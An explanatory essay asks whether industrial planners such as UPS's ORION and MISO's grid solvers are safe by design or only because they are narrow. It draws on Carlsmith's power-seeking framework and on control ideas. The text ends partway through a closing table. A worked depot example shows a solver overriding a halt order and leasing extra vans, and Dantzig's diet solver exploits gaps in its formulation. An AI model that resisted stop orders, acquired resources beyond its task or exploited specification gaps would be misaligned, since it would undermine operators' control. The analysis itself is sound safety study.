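# Are Industrial Planners Safe by Design, or Only Because They Are Narrow?

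## What are industrial planners, and what is the dispute about?

An industrial planner is deployed software that searches for a good plan or schedule within a formally described problem. Delivery companies use planners to route vans, grid operators use them to decide which power plants will run tomorrow, and airlines use them to assign crews to flights. In each case, people first write the problem as a formulation, which consists of variables (the decisions to make), constraints (the rules a plan should obey) and an objective (the quantity to minimize or maximize). A general algorithm, called the solver, takes the formulation and returns the best solution it finds.

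Industrial planners pursue objectives, often more effectively than people could by hand, and their output directs trucks, turbines and staff. Yet none is known to have sought power beyond its task, which is why they interest people who study AI risk. One explanation is that planners lack the knowledge and abilities to try. The other is that people build them with limited objectives and a fixed list of permitted outputs. If the second explanation is right, the same design might restrain far more capable systems.

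### One morning at a parcel depot

The American parcel company UPS runs a very large planner called ORION. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by five UPS employees, describes how it works. ORION puts one driver's stops in order. A typical driver makes 140 to 160 stops a day, and UPS expected to have all 55,000 of its US drivers on the system by the end of 2016.

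Loading starts early in the morning and takes about four hours. Every minute during loading, ORION collects the list of packages in each van and builds a new route from scratch. Drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, so a finished route has to be ready at that moment. UPS estimated that one idle minute per driver per day would cost it $15 million a year.

Engineers at UPS set ORION's objective by trial and error. ORION minimizes a total cost that adds up travel, the driver's waiting time, penalties for late arrival, and penalties for serving a customer much earlier or later in the route than usual. The first version lacked the penalties for unusual positions. After months of road tests, the engineers concluded that drivers could not use its routes, because the routes followed no consistent pattern from day to day and put business deliveries near the end of the afternoon. The engineers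 later raised the cost of trips that involve left turns or zigzagging across a busy street, since both make accidents more likely.

Dispatch supervisors at each depot read the plan first. They watch how much work each van has, shift packages between vans, and can make ORION leave a safety margin before delivery deadlines. During the rollout, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, supervisors could see a map and an estimated arrival time for each stop, while drivers saw only the order of stops. Drivers carry out the plan, and Holland and colleagues admit that some can still do better than ORION.

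### What power-seeking means

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, access or influence in ways the operators did not intend, including by resisting shutdown. For example, UPS temporarily gives ORION more processing capacity every Christmas season to handle the extra parcels. This is not power-seeking, because the company decided on it, but it would be if ORION had obtained the same capacity on its own.

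Many harmful malfunctions also fall outside the definition. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives an example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that much of the later debate takes as its starting point. He imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid, whose designers want it to supply two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it cut one of them off during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but the system has not hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, and it does not resist when people try to take back control of the grid. Carlsmith considers it much less dangerous than a system that would do either, because people can notice the fault and correct it.

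The usual reason to expect a machine to do such things is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. Even an agent that pursues some power need not pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the argument for catastrophe requires.

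ORION illustrates the gap between those claims. Its routes are approximate because an exact calculation would take too long, so more computing power would probably make some of them cheaper, yet ORION makes no attempt to get it. Thorstad's explanation of his own restraint doesn't apply to ORION. He leaves the bank alone because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. A route optimizer has no such values, so something else must explain why it doesn't seek power.

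### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's report concentrates on systems that combine three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outdoes the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans and carries them out in order to reach objectives, and it relies on a world model to do so. A world model is a system's internal representation of how the world works, including people and the system's own situation.
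- **Strategic awareness.** That world model is good enough to represent what gaining or losing power would bring about, and the system plans with it. Carlsmith offers a rough test: could the system work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off?

Carlsmith defines agentic planning broadly, which makes it hard to dismiss industrial planners on the ground that they are not agents. Under his definition, a system may plan only when someone gives it a task, and have no objectives between tasks. Its plan may aim at a single action. It need not have long-term objectives or be able to learn on the job, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. He includes MuZero, a program that plans moves in board games and Atari games.

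He excludes the mere production of plans. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model an agentic planner, unless it selects its words to promote some objective of its own. ORION is harder to classify. A human driver executes the route, which counts against calling ORION an agentic planner, but ORION selects its one output, the order of stops, because that order scores best on its objective. This looks much like planning toward a single action. The safest reading is that industrial planners are close enough to agentic planners that we cannot judge their safety by whether the label applies. If they are harmless, it is probably for some other reason.

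In a later essay, the second in his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith added the condition that the system's search has to include what he calls rogue options, meaning plans that involve seeking power in unintended ways. A system could understand how power would help it and still never evaluate a plan for getting some. The two explanations of the planners' record differ in how much they emphasize what a planner knows and which plans it considers.

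### The two explanations

According to the narrowness explanation, planners are safe because they are limited. ORION works with stops, travel times and deadlines. Its formulation doesn't include UPS, a data center or an off switch, so it cannot represent a plan to protect itself from shutdown, let alone reject one. It also cannot invent new kinds of action. On this view, the bounded objective adds little safety, because any objective is fairly harmless in a system that represents so little of the world.

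Builders of AI have traditionally given their systems a fixed, known objective. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) grants that this has worked increasingly well, but he expects it to become untenable in real-world applications because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he contrasts the real world with artificially defined settings such as a simulated chessboard, and warns that more capable machines with fixed objectives could escape human control altogether. Russell's argument is general, but it applies to delivery vans too. UPS got its objective wrong the first time, and some of the routes were unusable. A similar error in a system that understood the company, its staff and its own situation might do much more harm.

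The design explanation starts from the same facts and attributes the planners' safety to two restraints that people built in. One is the bounded objective, which is limited in time, scope and resources, so that effects outside those limits do not count. ORION's total covers one van's route on one day, so a stronger position next week would not improve it. The other restraint is the action menu, the complete set of actions or outputs a system can choose among. ORION's menu contains only possible orders of stops. Carlsmith's later essay uses the matching terms "motivation control", for shaping what a system aims at, and "option control", for shaping what it can do.

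Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of building AI along these lines, thinks such restraints could hold even in very capable systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that not every goal leads to power-seeking subgoals, and that strong optimization for a bounded task can itself constrain what a system does. He also argues that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. For example, a translation system may benefit from knowing a great deal about the world and still do nothing except translate. On this basis, he proposes providing general AI capability through many bounded services, an approach he calls comprehensive AI services.

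### Three things that go by the name of capability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "capability", which covers at least three things that can vary separately.

*Strength of search* is how good a plan the system can find among the candidates open to it. Using a faster solver on the same delivery problem increases only this. *Breadth of the world model* is how much the system represents. A delivery planner might represent only streets and deadlines, or also customers' moods, the company's budget and the computers it runs on. *Openness of the action menu* is whether the system can invent new kinds of action or has to choose from a list fixed in advance.

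A planner's menu can be very large and still be closed. Before any rules apply, a driver with 150 stops can visit them in 150! different orders, a number with 263 digits. But every item on ORION's menu is a sequence of deliveries, so it doesn't include phoning a customer to negotiate a later deadline, even though that might save more fuel than any of them.

Both sides of the argument also cite planners' closed list of options. Defenders of the narrowness explanation say that planners lack open-ended search and call this a missing ability, while defenders of the design explanation call the same closed list a safeguard. They may be describing the same fact, so it helps to ask what would happen if things were different.

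### Two counterfactual questions

Suppose UPS kept ORION's design, including its objective and the set of delivery orders it can choose from, but made it far more capable, with a much stronger search and a world model as broad as a well-informed person's. Would the system stay safe?

Now suppose someone loosened ORION's design without changing its capability. ORION would keep its present search and maps, but its objective would have no time limit, or it would have authority to spend money and change its own penalties. Would it become unsafe?

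The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Loosened design, same capability: still safe | Loosened design, same capability: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Same design, higher capability: still safe** | Either restraint is enough alone | The design does the work |
| **Same design, higher capability: unsafe** | Narrowness does the work | Safety needs both together |

These questions count the action menu as part of the design, because the builders write it down. The division between design and narrowness is not perfectly clean, however. Adding an email account to ORION's menu would have no practical effect, because nothing in ORION represents what an email does. Some ways of loosening the design have little effect until the world model grows as well.

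Still, the table shows that the two explanations can both be true. In the top left cell they are, and either would have been sufficient alone. The table also shows why a long clean record cannot by itself decide between them. Planners like ORION are both narrow and bounded, so we would expect them to have a clean record in any of the four cells.

Narrowness can itself be a design choice. Carlsmith lists specialization among the ways of keeping an AI system under control, for example by building it to be good at one kind of research but bad at hacking and persuasion. If someone chooses a small world model to make a system safe, the system is safe both by design and because it is narrow, so there is no need to choose between the two explanations.

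It then matters why the builders chose narrowness and whether they will keep choosing it. Carlsmith warns that safety strategies based on limited capability conflict with strong incentives to build more capable systems. UPS limited ORION for practical reasons. Its engineers left out the assignment of packages to vans because changing both procedures at once would have disrupted the depots and made it harder to win over the staff. By the time Holland and colleagues published their account, UPS was already working on optimizing the van assignments too.

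## How does a solver choose a plan, and what can it not choose?

Extending ORION from routes to van assignments means adding decisions to its formulation, because a solver decides only what someone has written down as a variable. Many industrial planners use a kind of formulation called a mixed-integer linear program. Its standard form is short:

> minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where some entries of x must be whole numbers

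Here x is the list of decisions and c lists the cost per unit of each decision, so c·x is the total cost. Each row of the table A, with the matching entry of b, gives one rule, such as the most a van can carry. The program is linear because the total cost and the amount each rule limits are sums of decisions multiplied by fixed numbers.

The whole-number requirement makes these problems hard, and ignoring it and rounding afterwards is rarely safe. Laporte (2023) points out in *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* that producing 1,000.3 barrels of oil is about the same as producing 1,000, but a plan that needs 4.3 tankers may not work with 4. Variables that can only be 0 or 1 represent yes-or-no decisions. *Mixed Integer Programming Basics*, a primer from Gurobi, which makes a widely used commercial solver, gives building a warehouse and buying a new machine as examples.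 Both are ways of acquiring resources, so acquisition is an ordinary option in industrial formulations.

A made-up example shows when a solver takes that option. A depot must deliver 100 parcels a day for five days. Its own vans can carry up to 80 a day at no extra cost, and a courier company charges $3 for each parcel it delivers. The formulation has two variables for each day, the number of parcels the vans carry and the number outsourced. They must add up to 100, and the first cannot exceed 80. The cheapest plan outsources 20 parcels a day, which costs 5 × 20 × $3 = $300 over the five days.

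The modeler, the person (or, lately, the language model) who writes the formulation, now adds the option of leasing a van that carries 40 parcels a day and costs $200 a week. The modeler adds a variable y, which is 1 if the depot leases the van and 0 if it does not. The objective gains the term 200y, and a new rule limits the leased van to 40y parcels a day. The solver sets y to 1 because the week then costs $200 instead of $300. It would not lease a second van on the same terms, since that would add $200 and save nothing.

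### Branch and bound

A solver could try both answers to a single yes-or-no decision, but 30 such decisions have more than a billion combinations, and industrial problems can have millions of variables. A method called branch and bound finds the best combination without examining most of them. According to the book chapter *Introduction and Concepts*, the solvers SCIP, Xpress, Gurobi and CPLEX all use it as their basic algorithm.

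The solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem called the relaxation. In the depot's relaxation, the best answer is to lease half a van, which carries exactly the 20 extra parcels a day and costs $100. Nobody can lease half a van, but no real plan can cost less than that $100, because dropping a requirement never rules out a plan.

Next the solver branches, splitting the problem in two around the fractional value. In Gurobi's example, a variable that has to be a whole number comes out at 5.7. One new problem requires it to be at most 5, and the other requires it to be at least 6. This rules out 5.7 but keeps every whole-number plan in one of the two problems. At the depot, one branch has y = 0 and the other has y = 1.

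The solver then relaxes each new problem in turn. With y = 1, the cheapest plan costs $200 and all its values are whole. This plan becomes the incumbent, the best real plan found so far. With y = 0, the relaxation costs $300. Any real plan in that branch must cost at least $300, so the solver discards the whole branch, a step called pruning. In a larger problem, the discarded branch might contain millions of combinations of other decisions, and the solver would never check them. A branch also ends when its rules contradict one another or when its relaxation already has whole values.

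Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch and bound for general mixed-integer programs in 1960, in *An Automatic Method of Solving Discrete Programming Problems*. They note that the method needs only the techniques of ordinary linear programming. They had started from a refinery-planning problem at British Petroleum. Laporte recounts that they had no computer, so they worked on desk calculators and kept the intermediate results on paper in a folder. He considers branch and bound still the only method available for general mixed-integer programs.

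Every intermediate step of the algorithm has a plain meaning. Each page in Land and Doig's folder was the original problem with a few extra limits on its variables, and the solver never works on anything else. The fact that two people could run the algorithm by hand is less relevant and does not make it safe, since people could in principle also work through a neural network by hand.

Modern solvers add many refinements, but these don't change what the variables stand for. One is presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. In an example from Gurobi's primer, three variables must add up to at least 15 and have upper limits of 7, 3 and 5. Only the upper limits themselves add up to 15, so the solver can fill in those values and delete the variables. Another refinement is the cutting plane, an extra rule that excludes fractional answers without excluding any whole-number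 plan.

With these refinements, a problem's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Gurobi (2022) described a problem with about 3.4 million yes-or-no variables that its solver finished in 70 seconds through presolve alone. Another problem had only 56 variables, and the solver had still not finished it after examining 140 million branches. Size also doesn't indicate how broad a solver's world model is.

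### How a solver proves that its plan is good

The mathematician William Cook finds two origins of the method earlier than Land and Doig. One is a 1957 paper by Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne, which did not give an automatic algorithm. Cook (2012), in *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*, describes their approach as a flexible system for proving that a plan is optimal, and solvers still provide such proofs.

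During the search, the solver tracks the cost of the incumbent and the best bound, which is the lowest cost that any unfinished branch could still achieve. The true optimum always lies between them, as Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains, and the difference between them is the gap. Suppose the depot's solver has examined y = 1 but not yet y = 0. The incumbent costs $200, the best bound is still the $100 from the first relaxation, and the gap is $100. Once the solver finishes the y = 0 branch, the bound rises to $200 and the gap falls to zero.

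A gap of zero proves that the formulation contains no better plan, so more computing power could not improve the result. Solvers usually stop a little earlier. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) reports that commercial solvers accept gaps between 0.01% and 0.0001% by default. Even the unfinished 56-variable problem ended with a gap of 0.09%, which is close enough for most business purposes.

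Ordinary solvers round numbers as they calculate, so the proof could contain small errors. Hoen and Gleixner rechecked the decisions of one solver, SCIP, in exact arithmetic. In the vast majority of cases, every decision was correct. On numerically difficult problems, the errors usually affected only a few branches.

Users who need certainty can now have SCIP produce a certificate. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a file containing the exact problem, the solution, the claimed bounds and every step of reasoning that connects them. A separate program can check the file without relying on SCIP. Producing a certificate requires SCIP's exact mode, which runs about ten times slower than the default but can still handle substantial problems. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) uses such certificates to prove one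 case of Chvátal's conjecture, a statement about families of sets. The proof splits the case into 38 subproblems, and a checker validated its 14 gigabytes of certificates in about 33 minutes of processor time.

However, SCIP's optimality certificate covers only the search after presolve, and presolve needs a separate check. More importantly, an optimality certificate does not check the formulation itself. *RPX* (2026), a paper about checking one formulation against another, notes that the usual certificates concern a single formulation. They cannot reveal that the modeler typed the wrong van capacity or left out a rule. A certificate also would not have made the routes from UPS's first objective any more usable.

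### Planning with actions, and planning again

Russell groups operations research with automated planning and control theory. In all three, he writes, people define the objective and the machine does the rest. The three fields formulate problems differently, but their formulations limit what the machine can choose in much the same way.

Classical planning looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Its usual framework comes from STRIPS, a program that researchers at SRI wrote for Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) defined each action by a precondition and two lists of facts, those the action makes true and those it makes false. For example, loading a parcel requires the parcel and the van to be at the depot. It makes "parcel in van" true and "parcel at depot" false.

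*Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) gives the modern definition. A planning task consists of a set of facts that can be true or false, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a is available only if all its preconditions are in s, and it changes the state to

> s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The new state is the old one minus the facts the action deletes, plus the facts it adds. Many versions also give each action a cost. The best plan is then the sequence of actions that reaches the goal with the lowest total cost, as in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026).

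Classical planners can find sequences that nobody expected, which may look inventive, but every step still comes from the finite set and changes only the parts of the world that its lists mention. Fikes and Nilsson's later *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993) calls this second restriction the STRIPS assumption. If the lists for "drive to customer" mention only the van's position, then in the planner's model, driving uses no fuel and makes no noise.

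This assumption does not hold in the real world. Fikes and Nilsson recall that Shakey often ended up in a different state from the one in its plan, so the team wrote a separate program to check its progress and request a new plan when necessary.

Model predictive control replans routinely, and engineers use it for systems that must keep responding to events, such as robots. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the cycle. The controller estimates the current state, finds the best series of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, measures the result and solves the problem again. A depot run this way would plan five days ahead every morning but follow only that day's part of the plan. Robots cycle through planning and sensing much faster. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives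 the example of a drone whose trajectory planner runs about ten times a second.

If x is the state, u the action and n the number of steps in the horizon, a typical objective is

> minimize c(x₁, u₁) + c(x₂, u₂) + … + c(xₙ, uₙ) + V(xₙ₊₁)

The term c is the cost of each step, and a prediction rule xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) connects one state to the next. The last term, V, is a terminal cost that depends on the state at the end of the horizon. A modeler can use V to represent what happens after that, so an objective with a short horizon can still depend on the distant future.

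A solver carries very little from one run to the next. *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which each new run receives the latest measured state and usually the previous plan, shifted by one step, as a first guess. The guess speeds up the search without changing the objective. In *Amortized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), even the target is a fresh input at each step.

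### A halt order at the depot

Suppose inspectors find a gas leak at the depot, and the manager orders all deliveries to stop after day 2. If someone ran the solver again, it would return the same five-day plan, including the leased van, because nothing in the formulation represents the order. For the same reason, this would not be disobedience. The manager would stop the deliveries by not sending out the vans.

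The modeler could instead add the halt to the formulation as a rule that deliveries on days 3, 4 and 5 are zero. But no plan could satisfy both this rule and the rule that the depot delivers 100 parcels every day. The usual remedy is to allow undelivered parcels but penalize them in the objective.

Google explains the technique in its documentation for OR-Tools, an optimization library. In its example, three customers need deliveries totaling 60 units and the only vehicle holds 50. The modeler sets a penalty of 100 for each customer left out. The solver then drops one customer and finds the shortest route for the other two. If the penalty is too small, the solver may skip customers it could have served, because the penalty is less than the distance that driving to them would add.

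At the depot, the modeler sets the penalty at $10 per undelivered parcel. On the first two days, the solver outsources 20 parcels a day, for a total of $120. Over the other three days, 300 parcels go undelivered, which adds $3,000 in penalties and brings the week's cost to $3,120. The solver no longer leases the van, because over two days it would cost $200 and save only $120 in courier fees.

Finally, the modeler adds a yes-or-no variable z, labeled "ignore the halt". The rule for the last three days now limits deliveries to 100z a day, so they can go ahead if z is 1. Choosing z = 1 costs nothing. The solver now has four combinations to compare:

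| | No leased van | Leased van |
|---|---|---|
| **Obey the halt (z = 0)** | $3,120 | $3,200 |
| **Ignore the halt (z = 1)** | $300 | $200 |

The solver picks the cheapest plan, so it leases the van and ignores the halt. Someone who saw only the output might well be alarmed, because the plan acquires a vehicle and overrides a stop order, and an optimality certificate would confirm that it was the best choice.

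The solver chooses its plan by comparing four numbers, although the result resembles resistance to human control. The variable z has no meaning for the solver beyond its place in the rules, so the solution would be the same if the modeler relabeled it "open a window". The solver has no representation of a manager, and the order halts the vans, not the solver.

The solver's plan ignores the halt only because the modeler represented the halt, included an option to ignore it (z), and gave that option no cost. Changing any one of these choices would have prevented this. If the formulation left out the halt, the solver would have nothing to override. Without z, no plan could cost less than $3,120, however long the solver searched. And if ignoring the halt added more than $2,920, the cost difference between the best plan that ignores it and the best that follows it, the solver would choose the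 plan that follows it.

A price gives weaker protection than leaving the option out. Suppose someone later raises the penalty for undelivered parcels to $20, perhaps after customers complain. Obeying the halt now costs $6,120, so the $3,000 price on ignoring it is no longer enough, even though nobody has changed the halt or its price. Leaving z out creates an enforced limit, a restriction that the system cannot break because no plan expresses breaking it, so it holds however high the penalty is.

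The example is contrived, since few modelers would knowingly let a planner ignore a safety order at zero cost. But each of the three choices is reasonable by itself. A planner should account for closures, an override might be there for false alarms, and a cost might be zero because no one has supplied a figure yet. In a large formulation that several people maintain, all three could be present without anyone having decided to combine them.

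### Actions without variables, effects without terms

A solver cannot choose an action that no variable represents. The depot's solver will never plan to bribe the gas inspector or spread a rumor about the courier company to bring its prices down. No combination of values represents these plans, so the solver never evaluates them. A stronger solver would not find them either, because it would only search the same combinations faster.

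This limit applies to the solver's output, and people decide what that output does. The number 20 in the courier column becomes an order only because a clerk or another program treats it as one. A programmer could change the depot's real action menu without changing the formulation by connecting the same column to a system that hires temporary drivers. A solver can also have harmful effects that it did not select by comparing plans, such as crashing other programs by using up a computer's memory.

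A solver also cannot give weight to an effect that appears in neither its objective nor its rules. The depot's solver therefore does not pursue market share or its own survival, but it does nothing to protect the people near the gas leak either. The halt order was the only part of the formulation that reflected them, and it had no force because overriding it carried no penalty.

Russell accepts fixed objectives where people can specify everything that matters within the machine's "scope of action". A short action menu makes this condition easier to meet. When the depot's solver could only divide parcels between vans and a courier, total courier fees were a fairly complete measure of what its choices affected. The same kind of objective became dangerous once the solver could also ignore the halt. The two restraints in the design explanation therefore depend on each other, because an objective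 that is good enough for one menu may be badly wrong for a longer one.

Finally, a solver cannot carry an aim from one run to the next unless someone writes it in. Next Monday's run at the depot starts from new parcel counts, and no goal of getting more vans carries over from the last run. Modelers sometimes include information from past runs, as UPS did with ORION's penalties for unusual positions, which let earlier days affect today's plan.

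Adding future needs to the objective can make the solver lease more vans than the parcels require. Suppose the depot's manager wants to be ready for a busy season, so the modeler credits the plan with $250 for every leased van on hand on Friday evening. Each van costs $200, so each now brings a net gain of $50 whether or not it carries anything. If the formulation allows up to ten vans, the solver leases all ten, although one is enough for the parcels. If it sets no upper limit, the solver reports that the problem is unbounded, meaning the total can fall without limit. In the original formulation, the solver stopped at one van because the objective gave no value to a second.

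A run's effects can also outlast it, even if no aim carries over to the next run. If the lease ran for a year instead of a week, the van would appear in next Monday's data as part of the depot's fleet. Over many busy weeks, separate runs could build up a large fleet that was not in any single run's plan.

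## What does the record of deployed planners show?

The depot example is hypothetical, but real planners have been in use for decades. Some of their failures have stranded millions of people, but no reported failure involved a planner seeking power.

### The scale of use

MISO, the grid operator for 45 million people in 15 US states and Manitoba, plans with the kind of formulation described above. It uses mixed-integer programming to decide when each power plant should be on or off, according to *MISO*, an award citation from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. Its staff put the number of generating units at 1,460 in *Winter Readiness Technical Conference* (Kuzman, Rauch and Bleam, 2025) and at about 2,000 in *Regional View of Reliability, Load Growth and MISO's 2026 Priorities* (Curran, 2026). Curran also reports that more than $53 billion passed through MISO's markets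 in 2025.

Every morning at 10, MISO starts running its day-ahead market to decide which generating units will operate in each hour of the next day. *Learning Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Security-Constrained Economic Dispatch* (2021) reports that about 99% of MISO's on-or-off decisions come from this market. *Just-In-Time Learning for Operational Risk Assessment in Power Grids* (2022) describes two more planners that run during the day. One runs every 15 minutes and looks three hours ahead, and the other sets the output of every running unit every five minutes, or about 105,000 times a year.

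INFORMS reports that MISO's region saved between $2.1 billion and $3.0 billion from 2007 through 2010. That estimate is MISO's own and covers its markets as a whole, so only part of the savings came from the solver.

The number of drivers using ORION grew from 21 in 2008 to 38,456 in 2015. Holland and colleagues report that it cost more than $295 million to build and deploy, and INFORMS reports that it had saved more than $320 million by December 2015. Recalculating minute by minute, it could produce some 13 million routes in a morning, of which drivers follow 55,000.

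Refineries were early users of model predictive control. Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell's 2003 survey of vendors counted more than 4,500 industrial installations, with refining the largest group. In May 1999, NASA let its Remote Agent planning software command the Deep Space 1 probe.

### Five hundred gallons of vinegar

George Dantzig invented the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. In an early test in 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators used it to find the cheapest diet that met a person's nutritional needs. The work took about 120 working days, and the diet they found cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found with a clever shortcut.

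A few years later Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that he didn't care about the cost this time. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, so he had the program maximize the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

The first menu was odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data listed vinegar as containing no water, so every gallon counted as solid food. He removed vinegar, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, and the program prescribed two pounds of bran. When he capped the bran, it prescribed two pounds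 of molasses. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

By Dantzig's account, the solver worked correctly. Each correction removed one mistake from the formulation, and the next solution exploited whichever remaining mistake improved the objective most. The doctor's remark matters most because it identified the missing rule, which was so obvious to people that nobody had written it down. The errors did little damage because Dantzig read the menus before eating, though he did try four bouillon cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out.

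Modern planners have similar faults. In its first road tests, UPS found that some customers were not where the map placed them and that real travel times differed greatly from the recorded ones. It eventually bought a commercial map and corrected it with GPS records from its own vans. In its lessons from a recent emergency, MISO (2026) notes that its 15-minute planner could not distinguish some reserves stranded in the south of its region from reserves that MISO could deliver.

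### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates are right on average, a solver that picks the best-looking option tends to pick one whose estimate is too favorable. Suppose a depot is choosing among ten courier companies that would each really charge $300 for the week, and its estimates of their charges have random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $20. If it picks the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about $269, so the depot should expect a bill roughly $31 above its plan. With 100 couriers, the lowest estimate averages about $250 and the shortfall grows to about $50.

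Choosing the option with the best estimate favors options that were overestimated, so the chosen option tends to turn out worse than expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. For example, a route planner using a map with random errors will tend to favor streets that the map shows as shorter than they are. Searching more options makes the shortfall larger, and a certificate of optimality does not reveal it.

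The remedy is to move each estimate toward the typical figure before comparing them, moving the least reliable ones furthest. In the courier example, the adjusted estimates would all be near $300, so the depot would know what to budget and that its choice of courier hardly mattered.

### Flow through a closed switch

Some errors come from the solver's arithmetic. A solver accepts a yes-or-no variable as zero if it is close enough to zero, and Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default margin as 0.00001. This is normally harmless, but it can matter when a modeler multiplies the variable by a very large number to use it as a switch.

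Gurobi's manual gives the example of the rule x ≤ 1,000,000y, which should keep the flow x at zero unless someone pays a fixed charge to turn on the switch y. But if y is 0.00001, the solver treats the switch as off while 10 units pass through it, at one hundred-thousandth of the charge. This result, which engineers call trickle flow, "subverts the intent" of the rule, according to the manual.

At the invented depot from earlier, the modeler limited the leased van to 40y parcels a day, which is safe because 40 is small. Suppose a careless modeler had instead capped the van at 40 parcels in one rule and at 10,000,000y in another. The solver could then set y to 0.000002, which would let the van carry all 20 extra parcels. It would treat y as zero and report a plan that assigns those parcels to a van nobody has leased, at a weekly cost of less than a tenth of a cent instead of $200.

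Presolve would probably replace the ten million with 40 in a case this simple, but it may not find a safe replacement in a large formulation. Modelers can choose smaller numbers themselves, or tighten the margin, as AIMMS, another maker of optimization software, suggests in its manual page *Integrality Focus*.

A limit that depends on a switch variable holds only as well as the solver's arithmetic. In what is called trickle flow, a large multiplier can turn a tiny error in the switch into a real violation of the limit. An action with no variable in the model stays unavailable regardless of such errors.

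### Southwest, December 2022

In the last days of 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023). The cancellations began with a winter storm in Denver and Chicago, where a quarter of the airline's flight crews start work. Crews usually fly three-day sequences, so cancelling their first flight leaves later flights without staff.

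Southwest used separate planners for aircraft and crews. One, nicknamed the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, which staff called SkySolver, assigned pilots and flight attendants. Casey Murray, the president of the pilots' union, told a Senate committee that the two could contradict each other because a recovery plan for the aircraft might depend on crews who were somewhere else (*Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Murray, 2023).

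Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, said at the same hearing that the crew software never stopped working. His *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023) describes staff who could not keep up with the cancellations and fell behind in updating crew assignments. Without current assignments, the software could not find crews for the uncovered flights, and schedulers resorted to pencil and paper. By Murray's count, the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position, many of them on routes it had cancelled for passengers.

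Both witnesses had an interest in the outcome. Murray, who blames years of neglect by management, is a union leader, and Watterson's company was facing penalties. Their accounts of how the breakdown happened are still compatible, and two of Murray's points suggest that the solver was not the main problem. He testified that other airlines used the same crew tool during the same storm without trouble, and that Southwest had suffered a similar breakdown in October 2021. The Department of Transportation later fined Southwest $140 million for failing to help, inform and refund its passengers. Fortune (2025) reported that the department waived the last $11 million in December 2025, partly because the airline had invested in its operations.

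### A schedule that did what the airline wanted

The Indian airline IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852 from December 3 to 5, 2025, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026) summarizes the inquiry by India's aviation regulator, which named "over-optimisation of operations" among the main causes. The airline had focused on getting the most use out of its crews and aircraft, which left too little slack in its rosters. It then failed to properly implement revised limits on crews' duty hours.

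Crews bore some of the burden. The Tribune reports that the inquiry found IndiGo had stretched its rosters to maximize duty periods and relied heavily on transporting crew members as passengers to wherever it needed them next. According to Deccan Herald, the regulator also found deficiencies in the supporting software.

Large airlines generally build rosters with optimization software. If the objective, like IndiGo's, rewards hours of use, a solver will remove standby crews unless the formulation protects them, because they go unused on most days. The regulator held IndiGo's managers responsible and fined the airline 222 million rupees.

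### Did any of these failures involve power-seeking?

A failure can come from a wrong formulation, from weak solving or from bad use by an organization. Some of these cases mix them.

| Failure | Main fault | Closest thing to power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Dantzig's diet | Wrong formulation | A demand for 500 gallons of vinegar |
| ORION's first routes | Wrong formulation | None |
| MISO's stranded reserves | Wrong formulation | None |
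| Optimizer's curse | Wrong formulation (noisy data) | None |
| Trickle flow | Weak solving, made worse by the formulation | Use of capacity that nobody paid for |
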